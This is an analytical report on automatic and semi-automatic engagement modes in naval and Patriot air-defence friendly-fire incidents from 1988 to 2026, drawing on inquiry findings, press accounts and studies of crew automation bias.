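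Automatic engagement would probably have been no safer. Many anti-ship cruise missiles fly below the speed of sound, as jets do, so a doctrine statement meant to catch them can't exclude jets by speed alone. It has to rely heavily on conditions such as "not answering IFF", and IFF had failed. A person on watch could have noticed that the replies were unreliable and waited, but only if someone had reported the fault.

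The investigators judged that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". They wrote that he had low situational awareness, that his team failed to help him regain it, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shots. The Navy had already relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he too had failed, by not assessing the total risk to the group.

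In its public summary, the Navy gives three causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. It leaves out the faulty equipment, which is prominent in the passages The War Zone quotes. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships as well, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The emphasis on the crew's conduct is less convincing for Gettysburg, where the system was supplying poor data, than for Vincennes, where the crew misread correct data.

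### What inquiries can show

An inquiry can establish how a particular switch was set. Sharp could do so for the Phalanx on Stark, and Fogarty for the one on Vincennes, because they could compare testimony with technical evidence. Exact times are harder to establish. To reconcile the records of the attack on Stark, Sharp had to shift the times of some radio messages by a minute, when about two minutes separated the first launch from the first hit. Fogarty's analysts could not extract data from the Aegis display system, so they knew what the ship's computers held but not exactly what was on the large screens in front of the captain.

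The public versions of inquiry reports omit some of what the investigators saw, often the passages most relevant to operating modes, such as the doctrine statements on Vincennes. Investigators also have to decide whether anyone neglected a duty, so they examine in detail whether an officer checked a console but may treat the choice of mode as background unless someone broke a rule in choosing it.

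The largest gap in the public record is information about encounters in which crews held fire. Between June 2 and July 2, 1988, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. These figures are in the Vincennes report only because a shootdown followed, and they do not include the ships' settings or why the crews held fire. Without such records, nobody can calculate how often a crew in a given mode makes the right decision. In December 2024, Gettysburg's crew fired on two Super Hornets and targeted a third without firing, and the published accounts do not explain what stopped them.

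## Inquiries into the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. British and American bodies investigated, but the public record of these batteries' settings is less detailed than the record for Stark or Vincennes. The US Army's board of inquiry classified its reports. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a story by a Dallas television reporter who had traveled with the battalion involved in the F/A-18 case, found that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working.

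### The Tornado, March 23

A Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 0248 local time on March 23, as the aircraft flew home to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. British documents date the loss to March 22 because the clock the RAF used read 2348. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a short summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The board had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and US witnesses.

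The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the track by IFF and got no answer. Because the track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, the crew launched in self-defense. The track was a Tornado, and both men aboard died instantly.

The board blamed the criteria first. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons.

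The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had checked it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The aircrew could follow the procedures for a failed transponder only if they knew theirs had failed. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 query but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. However, having the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

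The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, and could reach its battalion only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It concluded that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

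Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human factors work on the system, says the crew had less than ten seconds for the same decision. That is too short to ask the neighboring battery whether any friendly aircraft were due, which the crew could have done in a minute. The British figure is probably better, because Hawley gives his in passing, as an example of how quickly crews must decide about ballistic missiles, and the computer had classified the Tornado as another kind of missile. However, he had read the Army's classified reports, so he may have been counting only the last part of the minute.

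### The F-16, March 24

The second incident happened on March 24, and US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, announced it the next day. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, a battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked its radar on to an F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

The battery's mode is known only from Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), which reported that the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover and that the radar then misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. The article does not give a source for this. If it is right, the battery had a human on the loop only nominally, since no one was at the console to stop a launch.

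No public source explains why the battery did not fire. The pilot's missile may have arrived first, the weapons control status may have ruled out automatic fire, or the launchers may already have been on standby because of the Tornado shootdown. The radar lock does not indicate which mode the battery was in, because the system tracks aircraft in every mode.

Pilots had come to expect Patriots to lock onto them. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a newsletter article that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes crews who dropped chaff, maneuvered hard and called the radar aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. The Air Force maintained that the F-16 pilot had not known the radar was American. Another F-16 pilot was unapologetic, saying that one fewer radar could now target them.

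### The F/A-18, April 2

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units in automatic mode kept their launchers on standby so that crews could take a second look before a launch. By then they had reason to distrust the system's tracks. In the weeks before the invasion, Riggs had watched a battalion in Kuwait struggle with false missile tracks. Once, an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, ran into the operations center shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks earlier, but no one told units in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce them for practice.

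The sequence on April 2 comes from a Central Command summary reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Riggs's unnamed Army sources, and Hawley, who had read the Army's investigation.

1. Just after midnight, two F/A-18s were near Karbala on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to its battalion's command post, which entered it as a missile track.
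2. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile too. Its screen gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position.
3. Each report made the others more convincing. Central Command found that the operators grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".
4. The tactical director at the battalion command post gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready."
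5. The second battery obeyed. It was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as it had a launcher available. Two interceptors left.
6. Nobody aborted them. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he had seen the launches and tried to evade, but they destroyed his aircraft within seconds.

According to Hawley, the tactical director only wanted to prepare to fire, but either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Both are forms of mode confusion.

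| | What the tactical director seems to have expected | What the battery did |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby | No one can fire | The computer treats the track as a target but has no launcher |
| "Bring your launchers to ready" | The launchers get ready and wait | The first available launcher fires |
| Next step | A separate order to fire, or to stand down | Only an abort in flight can save the target |

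Under the standby rule, the last human decision before firing was the launcher setting instead of the engage button, but the usual words for changing that setting sounded like an order to prepare. The person giving the order was also in a different vehicle from the switch. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes keeping launchers on standby as a practice that only some units adopted. If that was already true on April 2, the director had to remember which batteries were kept from firing by their operating mode and which by their launcher setting.

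Official descriptions of the order differ. The Washington Post wrote that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, which would be a clear order to fire. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, on NBC News Clone, quotes Central Command as finding that the center ordered the battery "to launch status" and that someone violated the procedures for this. The article is a poor source because it is a rewritten copy of a news report, but Riggs's sources also describe an order to bring the launchers up, which set off an automated launch. An order to go to launch status is more likely, since it fits Hawley's account and a journalist could easily have shortened "launch status" to an order to launch.

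### Would a second look have helped?

An officer who believed a missile would hit one of his batteries within seconds might well have ordered the shot anyway. If so, the mode confusion removed only the seconds between one order and the next.

The best evidence that the seconds before launch mattered comes from the second F/A-18, flown by White's flight lead. On the screen of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, that aircraft changed from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. According to Riggs, the officers there had orders to launch but waited, looked at the flight data and held fire. Those data show whether a track is moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. A soldier at the battery that shot down White could have called up the same data, but the battery fired first. The comparison is not exact, because the southern battery was further back and had more time.

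Whether a second look at the data would have exposed the error also depends on what the track was. Central Command describes operators who mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, in which case its speed should have shown them the error. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and thinks there was no object. In his account, an interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker, and found the F/A-18. If the false track showed a missile's speed, checking the data again would have reinforced the mistake. The Army's classified report may settle this, but the public versions don't.

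The next day, according to Riggs's sources, the same battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and the crew had lost contact with the battalion. The sources said the crew had authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system. Either the Air Force's ban on unapproved shots had not reached them, or the sources were wrong about the crew's authority. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. If one had been a missile, the crew could have been killed because they held fire.

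### Which shots were automatic

Sources differ on how automatic the 2003 shootdowns were. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the US secretary of defense, called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". Kahn and colleagues' CSET study describes some of the engagements as semi-automatic.

The British account of the Tornado shootdown suggests that a person ordered the launch. The Ministry of Defence does not name the engagement mode, but writes that the crew "launched the missile", had time to decide whether to engage, and could have delayed firing. The board's eight contributory factors include the instructions to aircrew but not automatic fire, which the board would probably have listed if it had occurred. The wording alone is weaker evidence, because a crew in automatic mode can also choose whether to stop the system, and a public summary might loosely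 call that a decision to engage.

Hawley, however, writes that standby launchers let the system "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that this was already the usual setting when the Tornado was lost. Both accounts can be right if the battery was in the separate automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which would have left the crew to decide whether to engage an anti-radiation missile. No public source confirms this setting, but it is the simplest explanation that fits both accounts.

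The word "autonomous" has caused some of the confusion. The British board listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working without its battalion's picture of the airspace. FlightGlobal reported this as the system "operating in autonomous mode", which a reader would naturally take to mean automatic fire. The battery would not count as autonomous under the Army's 2020 definition, because it still had a limited radio link.

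| | Tornado, March 23 | F-16, March 24 | F/A-18, April 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement mode | Probably semi-automatic for this target | Automatic, according to Government Executive | Automatic for ballistic missiles, with launchers on standby |
| Identification | No reply to IFF | Enemy, for unknown reasons | IFF result not public |
| Classification | Anti-radiation missile | Not public | Ballistic missile |
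| Crew action | Launched | Had left to take cover | Made launchers ready on the battalion's order |
| Time available | About one minute, or under ten seconds | Nobody was watching | Seconds |

The two deadly cases therefore differ in their level of autonomy. A person probably ordered the shot at the Tornado, while the computer fired at the F/A-18 after a person had unknowingly allowed it to. In both cases, people acted on the computer's wrong label, and nobody had independent information to correct it in time.

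### What the inquiries blamed

The RAF board blamed both countries. Besides the criteria, the training and the transponder, it faulted the routes given to returning aircraft, because the planners had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the board's work, added recommendations, including a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and an IFF check after takeoff. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, stressed that there was no single cause.

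Central Command placed less blame on the crew and more on the aircraft. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, because the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

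The findings of the Army's board of inquiry are known through passages that Hawley quotes. The board criticized training that emphasized "rote drills" over judgment, and a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". It judged Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". It recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the director had done what the Army had taught. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would discipline no one, so the recommendation seems not to have been followed.

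The Defense Science Board (2005) examined the whole campaign and published a short summary of a classified report. It named three failings. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The Army, Navy and Air Force systems did not share tracks well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control over major actions. It nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success.

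The Army Research Laboratory's inquiry came last and was narrower. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked how the Army had reached the point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than for another reconstruction of them. Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading the classified reports, interviewing people and watching crews train. It traced the shootdowns to designers who had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, and to automation bias among crews. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not cover this. Hawley also blamed his own profession, whose reviewers had seen signs of the problem in earlier tests without raising the alarm.

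Every inquiry except Central Command's criticized the trust that crews placed in the system, but these four findings were not fully independent. The RAF and Army investigators shared evidence, the laboratory worked from the Army board's reports, and the Defense Science Board heard briefings from the Army's program office and from Raytheon. The inquiries differ more on the remedy. A person probably did decide to fire at the Tornado, so returning the firing decision to a person may not solve the problem, though the Defense Science Board's report could leave readers thinking it would. Hawley is more careful, writing that operators who simply go along with the computer's recommendation are not in effective control, whatever the mode.

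### Two engagements out of eleven

The most quoted figure about Patriot in 2003 is a friendly fire rate of 18%. It comes from Hawley, who counted eleven engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The denominator includes only the times US batteries fired, so it leaves out the F-16, which no one fired at, and every friendly aircraft that a crew or the system rightly left alone.

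Hawley later called all eleven "ballistic missile engagements", but the computer had mistakenly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. It classified the other ten targets as ballistic missiles, one of them mistakenly. Eleven engagements are too few to say much about the error rate. If they were independent of one another, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 2% to 52%.

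The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims nine intercepts out of nine, while the Defense Science Board confirms eight and calls the ninth probable.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in 20,000. That rate understates the risk near a battery, because many of those flights never came close to one. The Defense Science Board calculated that about 60 batteries and 41,000 sorties allowed up to 2.5 million chances for a battery to detect a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error would eventually kill someone.

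A system that rarely misidentifies aircraft can still often be wrong when it fires if friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose the computer mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented figure). Over 41,000 sorties, it would produce about four false missiles. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of all the apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. With 900 real missiles and everything else the same, less than half a percent would be. The same automatic setting could therefore be reckless in the first war and sensible in the second.

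These figures cannot be used to compare one mode with another, which would require knowing how many false tracks crews saw in each mode and how often they fired. Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks during the war. If so, crews or the system declined to shoot at nearly all of them, and the eleven engagements are the wrong sample for judging the crews or the system.

### Remedies

The first remedies were restrictions. An Army briefing on the lessons of the war, which Government Executive obtained, advised crews to operate Patriot manually rather than in automatic mode. According to Trench Art, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to rely on unencrypted IFF, which worked better. The Air Force's withdrawal of engagement authority went further, because it applied even to shots that a person had decided to take.

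The Army then replaced standby launchers with a software setting called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in the Armed Forces Journal that, like standby, it keeps the system from firing by itself, but that operators must explicitly agree to each engagement. Permission to fire is now a separate step with its own name, so an order to prepare can no longer be an order to fire, as it was in the F/A-18 case. Weapon Safe also makes a battery set to automatic behave much like one set to semi-automatic.

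Other changes were meant to improve the tracks and have more people review them. The U.S. Army announced satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software that better identified and classified objects. A later software version, PDB-6, came with a new battalion Fire Coordination Center, modeled loosely on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. The air defense branch had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. Because decisions take longer with more people, the Army had to find out whether the center could make them quickly enough to engage ballistic missiles.

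Training changed least. The Army added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but according to Hawley it did not make courses much longer. His team and the Army's air defense school tested having experts coach soldiers through hard cases. The trial went well, and units were allowed to buy the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. Soldiers also kept moving to other jobs before they became really good at this one.

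### Did the remedies work?

Hawley's team observed an operational test of PDB-6 and the new command post after a training period that ended in the summer of 2006. Simulated friendly fire was "still all-too-frequent", and so were dropped tracks and lost connections like those of 2003. The team had warned beforehand that the crews were poorly prepared, so the test is weak evidence against the software but stronger evidence that better software did not make up for a lack of training. The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the training standard prepared them for, but the request to release the software to units took little account of this.

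In 2011 the Armed Forces Journal quoted the Pentagon's chief tester, J. Michael Gilmore, making the same complaint about the most recent Patriot test. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in tests of software upgrades, mainly when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for, but he gave no numbers. Unscripted test events are meant to be hard, so we can conclude from his observation that crews could still make the mistakes of 2003, but not how often a battery on duty would.

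## Combat reports from Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Gulf, 2022 to 2026

Crews have fired Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx in three conflicts since 2022, but the public has seen almost nothing from official investigations apart from the Navy's report on USS Gettysburg. Public information about operating modes comes from operators, military spokesmen, unnamed officials and outside analysts. Operators describing their own consoles are the most reliable of these sources. Spokesmen are usually well informed, but they speak for governments with their own interests, such as Ukraine's interest in getting more interceptors. Outside analysts can count missiles on video but have to guess which mode the system was in.

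### Two ships in the Red Sea

On January 30, 2024, the Aegis destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile fired by the Houthis in Yemen. Anonymous US officials told reporters that the missile had come within about a mile of the ship. It is unclear from public accounts whether the ship's missiles missed it or the crew never launched any.

The officials' account is good evidence that the gun fired, but no official has confirmed that it was in automatic mode. Automatic mode is the most likely setting because a missile covers the last mile in a few seconds, though an alert operator at the console could have fired in manual mode if the crew had seen the missile coming.

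A month later, the German frigate Hessen had more time before firing. Sprenger (2024) reported in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* that the ship, newly arrived in the Red Sea, fired two SM-2 missiles at an American MQ-9 drone and missed with both. According to the German website that broke the story, the drone's transponder was off and the shots came after nearby allies had been asked about the drone. A US official confirmed that the ship had targeted the drone, while Germany's defense minister acknowledged only two failed attempts to intercept an unspecified aircraft.

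Nobody has published the ship's mode, but the query suggests that a person decided to fire. If so, the crew did what critics of automatic mode ask for: they paused to seek information the system lacked. Either the allies they asked did not know about the drone, or the answer did not reach the ship in time.

### Ukraine: automatic mode against ballistic missiles

Ukraine's air force has been unusually open about Patriot's modes. In NV's *«ЗРК работал в автономном режиме»* (2023), the air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, described the first interception of a Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile. He said that crews engage such targets by pressing the "automatic" button, after which the system destroys whatever is flying, under human control. He also called this mode "autonomous", meaning that the system fires automatically, not that the battery has lost contact with headquarters.

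Twelve days later, on May 16, 2023, Russia fired six Kinzhals at Kyiv. In Glavred's *Ніч збитих Кинджалів*, Ihnat said Patriot had repelled them in automatic mode, "without human intervention". The brigade's commander, quoted in Babel's *The commander of the anti-aircraft brigade told how on May 16*, counted 16 ballistic targets of all types, arriving almost at once from different directions, most of them aimed at the Patriot battery. Even Hawley accepts automatic mode for this kind of attack. The commander also praised his crew's endurance, which suggests they stayed at their posts while the system fired.

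In hromadske's interview *10 seconds to destroy a missile*, the man who shot down the first Kinzhal over Kyiv says of ballistic missiles that "sometimes we launch as soon as the system locks on" and that the crew has "maybe one second to think". "We launch" could mean that someone presses a button for each shot or that the crew has set the system to fire by itself. With one second to think, the difference between the two is small. He adds that newer tools for detecting ballistic missiles earlier have given crews slightly longer to decide.

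Patriot engages ballistic missiles automatically, but by 2025 it was doing so less effectively. Ihnat said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025) that Russian missiles now swerve as they approach, which makes it harder to calculate where the interceptor will meet them.

A rough calculation shows why. A missile that accelerates sideways at a for t seconds moves off its predicted path by

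d = ½at²

A target that manoeuvres at 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity, is 100 metres from its predicted position after two seconds and 400 metres after four. These figures are illustrative and overstate the problem, because the interceptor receives new data in flight. But the newer Patriot interceptors destroy a target by colliding with it, so they need to be accurate to well under a metre.

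The error grows with the square of the time, so a crew can reduce it by firing later, but it then gives up the chance of a second shot. According to Kyiv Post, which summarized an article in The Times of London, Ukrainian operators often disable automatic targeting against the newer missiles and wait until the last possible moment to fire. This account is third-hand and conflicts with Ihnat's general statement that Patriot engages ballistic missiles automatically. Both could be true if practice changed between October 2025 and March 2026 or differs between batteries.

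### Scarce interceptors

Ukraine has also had to change how many missiles it fires. In December 2023, the journalist Marc Santora reported that defenders launched several Patriots at incoming missiles during a night attack on Kyiv. By April 2026, a Patriot commander in western Ukraine was saying that his crews used one interceptor per target. Konyk's *One missile per target* (2026) cites a video of him posted by the regional air command. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Air Force* quotes the same commander as saying that the firing doctrine calls for two to four missiles against certain complex targets.

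Official videos show successes, so they provide little evidence of how often a single interceptor misses. Litnarovych and Frolova, in *How Ukraine Uses One Patriot Missile Per Target to Stop Russian Ballistics*, call firing one interceptor per target high-risk and attribute it to the interceptor shortage. According to NV's *Ukraine would have enough Patriot missiles for several years* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in October that the United States had supplied 24 interceptors in three months, while Ukraine needed 350 a month.

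Suppose a battery has those 24 interceptors, each with an independent 70% chance of hitting, and more missiles are coming than it can engage.

| Interceptors per target | Targets engaged | Chance of stopping each one | Missiles stopped on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 70% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 91% | 10.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 99% | 6.0 |

Firing one interceptor per target stops the most missiles, but nearly a third of those the battery engages get through. If only six missiles were coming and the next delivery of interceptors was due the following day, firing four at each would be better. A battery that has run out of interceptors no longer has this choice. In Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026), Zelenskyy says that Ukraine stopped only one ballistic missile in a large attack because it had no interceptors left.

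The shortage may have changed the engagement mode, but this is less certain. In the headline of a July 2026 RBC-Ukraine article, an expert says the shortage forced Ukrainian air defense to switch to manual. Ihnat said in October that in automatic mode the system may launch several interceptors at one threat, according to UNITED24 Media's *What the US Spends on Patriot Missiles in the Middle East*. In Militarnyi's quotes, the commander in western Ukraine talks about the number of missiles but does not mention the mode.

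Crews can also save missiles without taking manual control. Even the 1987 version of Patriot let them hold some back for more important targets. If Ukrainian crews have to leave automatic mode to fire a single interceptor, the current software either lacks a setting for this or has one they do not trust. It is unclear from public sources which is true.

Cost is a clearer reason to keep a person in the loop against drones. According to Kyiv Post, a Patriot interceptor costs more than $3 million and a Shahed, the Iranian attack drone, about $70,000, so one interceptor costs about as much as 43 drones. A Shahed flies at roughly 50 metres per second, so a crew that detects one 20 km away has almost seven minutes to decide whether to use a missile or a gun. Cost and time therefore both favor semi-automatic mode against drones, but they conflict against ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's interceptor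 shortage makes that conflict worse.

### The claim that Gulf crews took shelter

The United States and Israel began their war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran attacked the Gulf states with missiles and drones. In late March, Russian websites reported that Patriot crews in the Middle East were taking shelter during attacks and leaving the system to engage targets in automatic mode, and that this used up interceptors. If the reports are accurate, the human was out of the loop regardless of the mode's name.

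The claim can be traced back some way:

1. The Times published an article on March 19, which the think tank RUSI lists on its own site as *Lessons US and Gulf could learn from Ukraine’s air defence warriors* (2026). A long Bulgarian version, Dnes.bg's *Какво могат да научат САЩ и Персийският залив от украинската ПВО?*, has unnamed analysts supposing that Gulf troops might leave their batteries to hide while Ukrainians stay at their consoles and fire manually.
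2. Kyiv Post's summary keeps "analysts suggest" but says that Gulf crews "often" do this.
3. A few days later, Rambler, a Russian news site, wrote that sheltering crews might explain the heavy use of missiles. It credited "Voenny Obozrevatel", which Life.ru identifies as a Telegram channel. Life.ru's own headline states flatly that crews abandon their positions.
4. 72news.ru, a regional site, added that, according to Raytheon, the computer can fire a battery's whole load of 24 interceptors at one target. Rambler has the same figure but does not attribute it to Raytheon.

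The Russian sites probably took the claim from The Times, although they do not cite it and may have had another source. The claim began as a guess by unnamed people, and no crew member or official has confirmed it.

It is conceivable, though, since Government Executive reported that a US crew did the same thing in Iraq in 2003, shortly before the radar locked on to a friendly F-16. Crews in the Gulf also had reason to hide. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Working To Better Protect Its Air Defenses* refers to attacks on air defense soldiers and their equipment there.

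The number of missiles fired per target is slightly better supported. A Ukrainian officer told The Times that he was astonished by reports of up to eight interceptors fired at a single target, so his account was second-hand. Robert Hamilton, a retired Army colonel, says in PBS's *Retired Army colonel explains why Patriot missiles are so valuable* that the only good evidence is what Ukrainian specialists said after working in the Gulf, and gives a figure of four to eight per ballistic missile. Ihnat blamed inexperience and automatic mode, but he said only that crews could have fired a whole launcher's load at one Shahed. Ukraine was asking for the same interceptors, so it had a strong incentive to describe other countries as wasteful.

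Ordinary firing practice could explain the more than 800 Patriots that, according to Kyiv Post, the United States and its allies fired in the first four days. Hindustan Times' *Gulf States in Race Against Time to Repel Iran’s Counterattack* reports that two or three interceptors per ballistic missile is usual, and that within about three days Iran had fired 174 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates and 70 at Bahrain. At that rate, those 244 missiles would require between 488 and 732 interceptors, not counting any fired at drones or in defense of other countries.

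In October, Zelenskyy spoke of about 2,000 Patriot interceptors used in the first 84 hours, which would be about eight for each of the 244 incoming missiles. That figure is hard to reconcile with *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says*, a late-August Associated Press story in Gulf News that puts use over the whole war at about 1,500.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters by mistake. All six crew members ejected safely. Both governments quickly confirmed the friendly fire but did not explain how it had happened. That month, the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported that unnamed sources had told the Wall Street Journal a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was involved, but that many experts and military sources suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery.

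Later reporting favors the explanation that a fighter was responsible. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* drew on sources who knew about the case, and El Balad's *من سماء الكويت إلى عمق إيران*, an Arabic retelling, specifies that a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot the aircraft down. The sources are anonymous and may be the same people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service lists all three aircraft as friendly fire losses. This confirms friendly fire but not which weapon was used. The two governments said in March that an official inquiry was under way, but no findings appear to be public.

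If a pilot fired, the case is not evidence about Patriot's automatic mode, although commentators have used it as such. Cumhuriyet linked it to a dispute at the time between the US defense secretary and the AI company Anthropic over fully automatic weapons. Kyiv Post followed its account of the shootdown with the analysts' guess about sheltering crews, which encourages readers to connect the two. Three losses in one incident do not by themselves show that a machine was engaging targets automatically, since the crew of USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets in about a minute and targeted a third, apparently by human decision.

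Each explanation also serves someone's interests. If a pilot's mistake was the cause, Kuwait and the United States would avoid awkward questions about a missile system that the United States sold to Kuwait and still helps maintain. The Ukrainian officer called the shootdown "clear negligence" while Ukraine was offering its expertise to the Gulf states.

### The blast in Bahrain

On March 9, 2026, an explosion over a residential area in Bahrain damaged about 60 homes and injured 32 people. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair examined video, satellite images and the pattern of damage. They concluded with moderate to high confidence that a US-operated Patriot battery had fired an interceptor over the neighborhood, and that the interceptor's explosion at low altitude probably caused most of the damage. They considered an Iranian drone less likely, partly because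 nobody had found drone debris.

In their reconstruction, the smoke trail of an earlier interceptor rose steeply, while the interceptor on video flew much lower and was at about 240 metres when it passed out of view. A low path would fit a shot at a low-flying target such as a drone. The system could have fired both interceptors by itself, or an operator could have fired again after a miss. A launch looks the same from outside in either case, so the video can't show which mode the battery was in. The battery's recorded data could, if its recorders were working.

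## Studies of crews and experiments with adjustable automation

An inquiry can at best establish which mode a crew had selected. Whether the crew could have noticed a mistake in time depends on their attention, training and habits. Psychologists have studied these by observing crews over several years and by running experiments that vary how much of the task is automated.

### The Patriot vigilance studies

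Major General Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" when he asked the Army Research Laboratory for help in 2004. Hawley, who led the resulting project with Mares and other colleagues, thinks automation makes both parts of the job harder.

Watching for a rare event is boring, but it is also tiring and stressful, and people can't do it well for long. Automation gives operators less to do from moment to moment but more status indicators to watch. A long run without errors also leads them to skip checks.

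The panic comes from a loss of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. An operator who has handled the tracks one by one already has most of this picture, but a supervisor has to build it when something looks wrong. Hawley cites considerable evidence that supervisors notice problems later and take longer to act. If rebuilding the picture takes 40 seconds, a crew with one minute to decide has only 20 seconds left to judge whether to stop a launch.

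Better training might shorten those 40 seconds, but the Army trained crews for air battles much as it trained them to set up the equipment, by drilling routines. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" for the resulting belief among crews that being good at the drills makes them ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions in the battery and battalion stations. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that, according to research, reaching even a journeyman's level takes several years of full-time work.

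The pattern continued after the 2003 war. Hawley's team found that the crews in the PDB-6 software test had completed their scheduled training events without reaching their performance goals. Staff at a separate advanced training facility said that crews often arrived needing remedial lessons before they could use it.

### When two modes amount to one

Hawley concluded from this work that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to. Suppose two crews go through the same series of exercises, in which the computer labels ten friendly aircraft as hostile.

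| | Poorly trained crew | Expert crew |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets refused in semi-automatic mode | 1 | 7 |
| Wrong targets stopped in time in automatic mode | 1 | 3 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down in semi-automatic mode | 9 | 3 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down in automatic mode | 9 | 7 |

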